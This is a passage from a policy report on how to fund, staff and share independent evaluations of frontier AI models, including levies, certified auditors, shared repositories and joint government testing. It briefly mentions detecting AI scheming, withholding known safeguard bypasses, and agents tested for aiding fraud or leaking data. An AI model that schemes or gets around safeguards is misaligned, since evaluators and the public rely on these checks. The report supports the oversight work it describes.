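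OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the protocols for its four assessors. A cooling-off period makes people wait before moving between an evaluator and a company, which directly addresses the problem of job offers. It would be more reassuring if an outside body set the period, since OpenAI is both the company being assessed and a possible employer.

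Neither Bak-Coleman nor Gyges shows that a donor or a friendship changed a result, and METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over its warning threshold is evidence that an evaluator with such ties can still criticize a developer. But the test in METR's own conflict policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. A conflict can meet that test without proof of bias, and a reasonable person could well have doubts about some of the ties described here. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would cost far less than replacing its staff or donors.

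### A voluntary industry fund

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls donations "unpredictable and insufficient" and proposes that frontier developers pool money in an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, would bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding. Evaluators would depend on the fund instead of the company they were assessing.

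The Forum already runs a smaller version, the AI Safety Fund. Its first contributors were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Their roughly $10 million, spread over three years, comes to only about $3.3 million a year for research grants.

A bigger fund could raise enough because its members are rich, but membership is voluntary. If five developers contribute equally and one leaves after a bad report, the other four must each pay 25% more or the fund must shrink. A developer can also stay out from the start and still benefit if the fund's work makes the public trust AI companies in general.

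Pooling developers' money does not remove the interests they share. Even rival developers would prefer assessments that are short, cheap and unlikely to delay a release, so a fund run by their association could favour evaluators who work that way without any member asking. An outside board could choose the evaluators instead, with contributions fixed for several years so that no member could leave because of one report. Developers could set this up without waiting for a law.

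### Fees that the law requires

Governments can pay for evaluation out of general taxes, as the UK does. This removes the influence a developer might gain by paying, and the UK institute shows that a rich country can raise enough money. But taxpayers bear a cost that a few companies create, and evaluators must compete with hospitals and schools for funding every year. A compulsory fee would make the companies pay without letting them choose the evaluator. Three American regulators show different ways of doing this.

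#### Drug reviews

A company that applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug in the US owes a fee whether or not the drug is approved. In fiscal year 2026, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. Makers of approved drugs also pay an annual fee for each product. By law, the FDA can collect these fees only if Congress keeps its own funding for drug reviews above a set level, so Congress can't simply replace public money with industry money.

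Paying still gives drug companies some influence. Every five years, before Congress renews the law, the FDA negotiates the fees and review deadlines with the industry. AI developers could use similar negotiations to ask for assessments that finish in time for a planned release.

The comparison with drug fees fails because the fee pays mainly for FDA staff to examine the results of clinical trials. The drug company pays for the trials themselves, which often cost far more than the fee. The closest equivalent in AI is a methodology review of the developer's own tests, and a fee that also paid evaluators to run new tests would have to be larger. Drug reviewers can also rely on established methods for judging a trial, while AI evaluators have none for detecting whether a model is scheming. A standard drug review takes about a year from application to decision, but an AI model may be out of date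 within months.

#### Nuclear inspections

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. It charges a little over $300 an hour for inspections and licence reviews, plus an annual fee of about $5 million for each operating reactor. It also stations inspectors at nuclear plants and moves them to another plant after some years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. Bak-Coleman sees these resident inspectors as the model for embedded AI evaluators.

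A nuclear plant pays for its inspectors, but they work for the commission, so the plant cannot hire them, dismiss them or negotiate what they may see. The plant also needs the commission's licence to operate. An embedded AI evaluator works under a contract with the developer and has no power to stop anything the developer does. The nuclear fee works largely because the commission already has the power to license and inspect plants. Without similar powers behind an AI fee, the evaluators it funded could still be refused access.

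#### Audits of public companies

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. Its budget was about $400 million in 2025, most of it from a levy on the listed companies. Each company's share of the levy rises with its market value. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, approves the budget.

Each company still chooses and pays its own auditor, and the levy pays for checks on the auditors' work. A similar system for AI would cost less than one that paid for every evaluation, because inspectors could examine a sample of them. But evaluators would still depend on their clients.

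The levy is also spread over thousands of companies, so no single company can do much damage by lobbying against it or leaving the market. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so each would provide a large share of an AI regulator's money. The regulator would need a reserve large enough to keep operating during a lawsuit or a refusal to pay.

### Verifiers certified by a state

California has chosen something closer to the audit model. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The bill creates a system for certifying independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that assess AI systems and models. The state's Government Operations Agency must certify them by 1 January 2028, according to Stan.

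The other bill, AB 1405, sets standards for the independence, transparency and integrity of AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must set up a register of auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody outside the register may carry out a "covered AI audit", meaning an assessment of internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

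In July, Illinois passed a law requiring major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. California's later standards don't go as far in this respect, although CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* repeats the governor's description of them as the first such standards in the US. Certification makes it easier to find a qualified auditor, but a requirement like the one in Illinois obliges a developer to hire one.

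OpenAI supported both Californian bills and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the bills because California would create its own auditing system while national and international standards were still developing. If each state required a separate audit of the same model, the added expense could be significant, though states could avoid much of it by accepting one another's audits.

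Developers would probably pay the verifiers they hired, as listed companies pay their auditors. Certification would then guarantee that a verifier met a minimum standard, but it would not stop a developer from choosing the most lenient one that did. Suppose there are five certified verifiers and each has a 20% chance of approving a particular risky model. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one would approve it is

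1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

A developer that could consult all five before choosing would therefore have a two-thirds chance of finding one that would approve the model. In practice the chance would be lower, because the verifiers' judgements would overlap. But a verifier that wanted more business would have a reason to become more lenient. With so few developers to serve, a verifier might have only two clients and could lose half its income by failing one.

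Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported that factories met the legal limit when they did not. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that tested a remedy on randomly selected factories. The experiment assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

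The result supports having someone other than the developer choose and pay the verifier. The researchers introduced both changes together, so the result can't show how much each contributed. The repeated measurements may also have mattered a great deal, and they would be harder to copy in AI. A second team can measure the smoke from the same chimney in an afternoon, but checking an assessment of a developer's training process could take months and would require the same access the first team had.

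### What a $100 million levy would look like

A levy could pay for assessments directly and use the Gujarat system to assign them. Suppose five developers each undergo two assessments a year, each assessment costs $10 million, and half of the money goes on wages. The levy would have to raise $100 million a year, slightly more than the UK institute's budget. Each $10 million could pay for a two-month investigation at the list prices estimated earlier, or most of the annual cost of a thorough government testing programme.

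The largest technology companies could easily afford this amount. In 2026 Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). These plans total up to $740 billion. The whole levy would be 0.014% of that, which the four companies together would spend in about 70 minutes.

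The comparison is imperfect because some of the capital spending has nothing to do with AI, and because the four companies don't include OpenAI or Anthropic, which would both pay the levy and have less cash than Alphabet or Amazon. But if the levy were split equally, Anthropic would pay $20 million a year, a tenth of what it expects to invest through the Accenture agreement.

Equal shares would be harder on a small developer, since a new company with $200 million in revenue would owe a tenth of it for the levy. If shares depended on revenue instead, a developer with 2% of the five companies' combined revenue would pay $2 million and one with 45% would pay $45 million. This is fairer to new companies, but it makes the fund depend on the largest payer. Collecting an extra year's money at the start would let assessments continue during a dispute.

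Finding enough evaluators would be harder than raising the money. At an assumed $250,000 per person, including benefits, the $5 million in wages for one assessment pays for 20 people for a year. Ten assessments would need 200 people, well above the combined technical staff of METR and UK AISI. If the money arrived all at once, evaluation organizations would mostly bid against one another and against developers for the same specialists. Starting with one assessment per developer would halve both the levy and the number of people needed, and leave time to train more.

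Strict conflict-of-interest rules would further shrink the supply of evaluators. Transluce has donors at Anthropic, Goodfire has taken money from Anthropic, and Accenture is a major Anthropic customer. A public body choosing evaluators by lot might find that no qualified evaluator was entirely free of ties to the developer or its rivals. It could disqualify evaluators with current financial ties, require a waiting period for people who have worked at a developer, and accept weaker ties if the evaluator disclosed them. It could also have a second evaluator repeat part of some assessments.

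A federal levy looks unlikely for now. Curi reported in September that the White House preferred to let the industry police itself. A state could try to impose a levy, and developers might accept one to avoid a different rule in every state. But if a law required developers to pay without requiring them to open their systems, even a well-funded evaluator would be left testing the public product. Any levy would therefore need to include a right of access like the European Commission's and penalties large enough to matter to companies of this size.

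## Shared computing, test suites and results

Evaluators often pay separately for the same work. Hugging Face gives the example of a developer, a university group, an audit organisation and a journalist who each run overlapping tests on overlapping models, because the earlier runs left only a score in a PDF or on a leaderboard. Evaluators could share much of what they now buy alone, including results, software, test questions, computers and secure facilities.

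### Results that others can reuse

A published score is of little use to another evaluator without details of how it was produced. Meta's LLaMA 65B model has scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on the MMLU exam because of differences in the testing software, according to *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026). The project of the same name provides a common format for results and a public repository for them.

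Each record describes one evaluation run. It lists the model, the service that hosted it, settings such as the token limit, the scores, and whether higher scores are better. It also shows whether the developer or an independent party ran the test. An optional second file contains every prompt, answer and score, plus the full sequence of tool calls for agents.

Converters can create these records in the common format from the logs of three widely used testing programs (HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect). A validator then checks that the required fields are present and warns about likely duplicates. Nobody may edit a record after the repository accepts it. A correction is a new record linked to the old one, so anyone can still reproduce an analysis based on the original. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how contributors can also post a score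 to the model's Hugging Face page with a link to the full record.

By May 2026 the repository covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, but many of its records lacked detail. About 71% of the results came from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. For 98% of results, the record did not identify the service that had hosted the model, and the choice of service can affect the score.

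Batzner and colleagues estimate the cost of rerunning all of these evaluations. They assume about 230,000 evaluations of 1,000 short questions each, with 100 input tokens and 20 output tokens per question. Grading by another language model adds 60% more tokens, for a total of 160,000 input and 32,000 output tokens per evaluation. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, one evaluation costs $0.96 and the whole collection about $221,000. At $5 and $25, the total is about $368,000. With a very cheap model and no grader, the total would be about $4,000, which they consider unrealistic.

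These totals don't measure savings, because nobody would otherwise have rerun the whole collection. They also far understate the cost of agent tests. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost $40,000 for 81 combinations of model and benchmark, or about $494 each. Sparing other evaluators about 450 runs at that price would save as much as the entire collection would cost at $0.96 per evaluation.

Hugging Face goes further, claiming that using each expensive result just twice would save more than all the methods for shrinking tests combined. Its own figures don't support this for agent tests, where using a result twice halves the cost per use, but keeping only medium-difficulty tasks cuts the cost of a test by a factor of 2 to 3.5. The claim is more plausible for tests that involve training models, because nobody has found a general way to shrink those tests.

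A model's answers to individual questions are more useful than its total score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for researchers to publish these answers routinely and offers a second shared repository, OpenEval. Batzner and colleagues showed one benefit when they reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the new scores with the official ones, question by question. On one benchmark, the official records for the Pythia models contained only empty answers, which had scored zero. The same models gave real answers when the team ran them locally, and their scores were low but above zero.

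Pooled answers might also let evaluators skip some runs. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which closed to entries on 30 November 2026, asked teams to predict whether a given AI system had answered a given question correctly. If such predictions become accurate, an evaluator could pay to run only the questions whose outcome is uncertain. The predictions, like shortened tests, are likely to be least accurate for a model with a new ability.

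#### What has to stay out of the repository

Results from secret tests are hard to share in full, because publishing the prompts would ruin the test. According to UK AISI, the Canadian institute recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their purpose and methods but withhold dangerous material, such as questions about weapons or successful ways around a model's safeguards. Without that material, other evaluators could not check the scores shared with them.

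Abbas and colleagues want a trusted central system for running private tests, because each test owner now sets its own access rules. The owner of a test could run it on request and return only the score. But with a closed model, the questions would still pass through the developer's servers.

Confidentiality agreements keep many results on unreleased models private until launch. Even then, a result for an early checkpoint may not apply to the released version. If a regulator doubts a developer's score, finding the same score in a shared repository doesn't verify it, so someone independent still has to pay for another run.

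### Inspect and its library of tests

UK AISI's free Inspect software supplies the parts that nearly every evaluation needs, including connections to models, a scaffold, scoring and detailed logs. UK AISI lists extensions built by others, including Anthropic's auditing tool Petri, Transluce's Docent for searching and summarising transcripts, and a Hugging Face tool for running tests on rented chips.

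Inspect Evals is a separate library of ready-made tests that run on Inspect. Allaire introduced it in *Announcing Inspect Evals* as a joint project of the institute, the nonprofit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. The library had more than 70 tests by mid-2025 and more than 120 by May 2026.

Volunteers added many of these tests in five-week groups, with one project manager for every five to ten engineers. Abbas and colleagues required a frontier model's score on the new version to come within 5% of the original result. Larger differences were fairly common, because the tests' creators often hadn't published their exact settings. Somebody had to repeat the manual checks whenever a test's code changed.

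This work was hard to fund. In Arcadia Impact's 2025 appeal for donations, *inspect evals*, the maintainers said they expected £53,000 from UK AISI for September to November. They had asked for enough to pay three full-time-equivalent staff and received enough for 1.2. Another $50,000 would bring the three-month budget to £90,000 and cover the full team. At that rate, maintenance would cost £360,000 a year, or about £4,000 for each of the roughly 90 tests then in the library. UK AISI's annual budget is more than 180 times that yearly cost.

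Donors provided the $50,000. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, wrote that a large funder should give the project hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Government institutes and METR rely on the tests, but individual users have little reason to pay because they can download them for free.

A poorly maintained library saves less money than it seems to. Staff at UK AISI and CAISI told the maintainers about tests that crashed and tools that failed without warning. Some users didn't trust the tests and did their own quality checks, so several organisations were again paying for the same work. An update to an outside software package also stopped some tests from working.

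On 8 May 2026 the project stopped accepting code for new tests. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that keeping so many in one package was "not sustainable", partly because a change to one could break another. Authors now keep each test in their own online repository and add it to a register. Users download a fixed version, so later changes can't alter their results unnoticed. By November, according to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, was maintaining the library, and only approved contributors could change its code.

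The register makes tests cheaper to share but leaves their authors responsible for fixing them. Most quality checks no longer block a submission and only inform users, who have to decide whether a test is good enough. A pinned version of a test also keeps its faults until the author corrects them, and an author who has finished a doctorate or changed jobs may never do so.

### Joint tests by governments

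The international network of government institutes, now called NAAIMES, has published three joint exercises. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) looked for a later exercise and found none.

| Exercise | Leaders | Tests | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili |
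| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Safeguards in ten languages, and hacking | In six languages, the automatic grader disagreed with people more than 5% of the time |
| July 2025 | Singapore, UK | Agents facing fraud and privacy risks in nine languages, and hacking | Automatic graders disagreed with people on about a quarter of tasks |

In the third exercise, institutes from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the European Commission tested whether agents would help with fraud or leak private information. The English task counts in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) add up to 158. The group took 148 from public benchmarks, often changing a question such as "how can I do this" into an instruction to do it. Kenya wrote the other ten, on phishing, impersonation and other fraud. The group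 translated the tasks into eight languages. Singapore ran the main tests, and people who knew each language reviewed the results.

Splitting up the reviews saved each country a lot of work. With two models, each language had 316 attempts to check. At an assumed ten minutes each, that is about 53 hours per language, or 474 hours for all nine. A country working alone would also have had to find reviewers for eight foreign languages.

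Human reviewers were still needed. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one automatic grader disagreed with human reviewers on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%. The graders were too lenient in most languages, so an institute that relied on them would have saved hours of human review but rated the agents as safer than they were.

In the hacking tests, doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens led to almost no extra successes for the two open-weight models in the exercise. The institutes warned that more capable models might behave differently, and UK AISI later studied ten models and found that all were still improving at 50 million tokens. The institutes also found that the models in the original exercise had run into software bugs on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed.

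Adan and colleagues classified what each institute did in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya and Canada contributed translations, reviews and analysis, but the published reports don't show either of them running a model. Kenya also wrote new tasks, which Singapore then ran and scored. The automatic graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, yet the Kiswahili speakers had little control over how the graders worked.

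The reports don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles. Adan and colleagues argue that each participant should have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. This would make an exercise slower and more expensive, because more teams would need computing and technical support. But an institute that has only reviewed transcripts may be unable to repeat the test on the next model.

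### Public computers

Governments already give researchers free time on large computers, which could remove most of the hardware cost of studying open-weight models.

| Resource | Capacity | Who can use it | Share for evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource pilot (US) | Time on existing public supercomputers, plus donated cloud services | US researchers and teachers | OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits in 2024 for work on safety, evaluation and social effects |
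| National Deep Inference Fabric (US) | Shared copies of large open-weight models | Registered researchers | – |
| CalCompute (California) | Still at the planning stage | – | – |
| AI Research Resource (UK) | 5,448 advanced chips in Bristol, about 1,000 in Cambridge | UK researchers and small companies | Priority for UK AISI |
| EuroHPC (EU) | About 24,000 advanced chips in its largest machine, JUPITER, plus other systems | Researchers and companies in participating countries | – |

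A dash marks a missing detail. The US pilot opened in 2024 with a call for projects on safe and trustworthy AI, including testing, but evaluators compete with scientists from many other fields. California's 2025 law on frontier AI set up a group to plan the CalCompute computing cluster and report by January 2027. Building the cluster depends on funding from the legislature.

The National Deep Inference Fabric, led by Northeastern University, is the best fit for white-box research. It keeps a large model running and lets many researchers share it by sending small programs that read or change the model's activations. Running a trillion-parameter model costs about $29,000 a month on the estimate given earlier, so 20 groups sharing one copy would each pay about $1,450 a month.

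Evaluation would need only a small part of a national machine. One per cent of the Bristol computer is about 54 chips, enough to run three copies of a model that size. At $2.50 per chip-hour, a year's use of those chips would be worth about $1.2 million. A guaranteed share would be especially useful because evaluators can't predict when an important model will appear, and an application that takes three months to approve may not be granted until after the next release.

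The other machines, like the UK ones described earlier, can't run a closed model without its weights. Even the credits OpenAI offered through the US pilot pay for use of its own servers.

Public computing also doesn't help evaluators who lack other resources. Adan and colleagues describe a speech-recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda that needed only about 20 hours on high-end chips, which would cost around $50 at the same rate. None of the African projects they surveyed had secured computing beyond its current work, and one benchmark depended on five separate short-term sources. A smaller allocation that lasted several years might have helped these teams more than a large one for a single project.

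### A neutral place to examine closed models

If developers won't send their weights to a public computer, evaluators could examine the models at a secure site that neither side controls. A public body would run it, screen visitors and check what they took away. Each evaluator would bring its own questions, and several could examine the same model without building their own secure facilities.

Sharing a single site could greatly reduce spending on security staff. At the salaries assumed earlier, five small evaluators that each hired two security specialists would spend $1.5 million to $2.5 million a year on them, while a single site with a team of four would spend $600,000 to $1 million. The site would also need powerful computers and staff who understood each company's software, and evaluators would still have to protect their own notes and private tests.

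Developers have good reason to object to storing weights at the site, because a building that held several companies' best models would be an obvious target for spies. They could instead keep the weights on their own servers and connect them to locked-down terminals at the site. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues recommend similar arrangements in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, where they propose on-site work and research APIs to give outsiders deeper access without exposing trade secrets. But the developer could then cut the connection, so the site would be neutral only if a contract or law kept the connection open.

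Britain has tried something similar with telecoms equipment. From 2010 specialists at a centre in Banbury examined the Chinese company Huawei's products and source code for security flaws. Huawei ran and paid for the centre, and a board led by a British security official later supervised it. The centre found serious faults, but it struggled to confirm that the code it had inspected matched the software running in British networks. An AI site would also need a reliable way to show that the model it examined was the one customers used.

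### Who should write which tests

Sharing tests also requires deciding who builds each one. Thurnherr and colleagues compare four options for a government institute: writing the test itself, writing it jointly with contractors, paying an outside group to work independently, or leaving it to the AI companies. Tests the institute writes itself are the most independent and can use classified information, but they are expensive and do little to develop other evaluators. Companies have the expertise and access, but also an obvious interest in a favourable result.

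The first step in their method is to identify who could build the test, given the skills, secrets, money and model access it needs. The second is to determine which of those candidates would be fast and independent enough. If the best-qualified candidate has a conflict of interest, the choice depends on whether a public body could tell if the test was faulty.

They recommend, for example, that governments build tests of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because such tests may require classified knowledge and deep access. For studies of whether public information from a model helps novices, and for hacking tests that use only prompts, they recommend that governments fund several outside groups and possibly require companies to build tests that others can verify.

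The novice example shows that the method is hard to apply without real prices. Thurnherr and colleagues assume that such a study would be fairly cheap to develop because it involves no long technical process, but the 2025 laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. Few outside groups could run a trial like that without a large grant, and a government that wanted to fund several would have to choose between fewer studies and smaller ones.

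They also suggest that institutes in countries with frontier developers could build and run the most critical tests for others. That would avoid a lot of duplication, but it carries a risk. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers, and a country that had given up its own testing would have had no alternative.

### When everyone uses the same test

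Developers have more reason to train for a test if many governments and customers rely on it, so a shared test may become uninformative sooner. Abbas and colleagues also warn that a shared library could create "evaluation monocultures", in which everyone overlooks the same abilities and copies the same errors.

If five governments use the same test, and it has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous ability, there is a 10% chance that all five will miss it. If they instead divide three independent tests among themselves, each with the same 10% chance, the chance that all three miss the ability is 0.1%. The benefit would be smaller in practice because real tests would miss some of the same things. Three sets of biology questions at the price of LAB-Bench would also cost $8.7 million, compared with $2.9 million for one.

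That cost is probably worth paying when testing for severe dangers. Institutes could use the same software and scoring rules but write separate secret questions, exchanging only enough of them to check one another's work. For ordinary abilities, such as answering questions about tax law in French, a shared public test is usually good enough, and its users can put the savings towards replacing it when its scores stop being informative.
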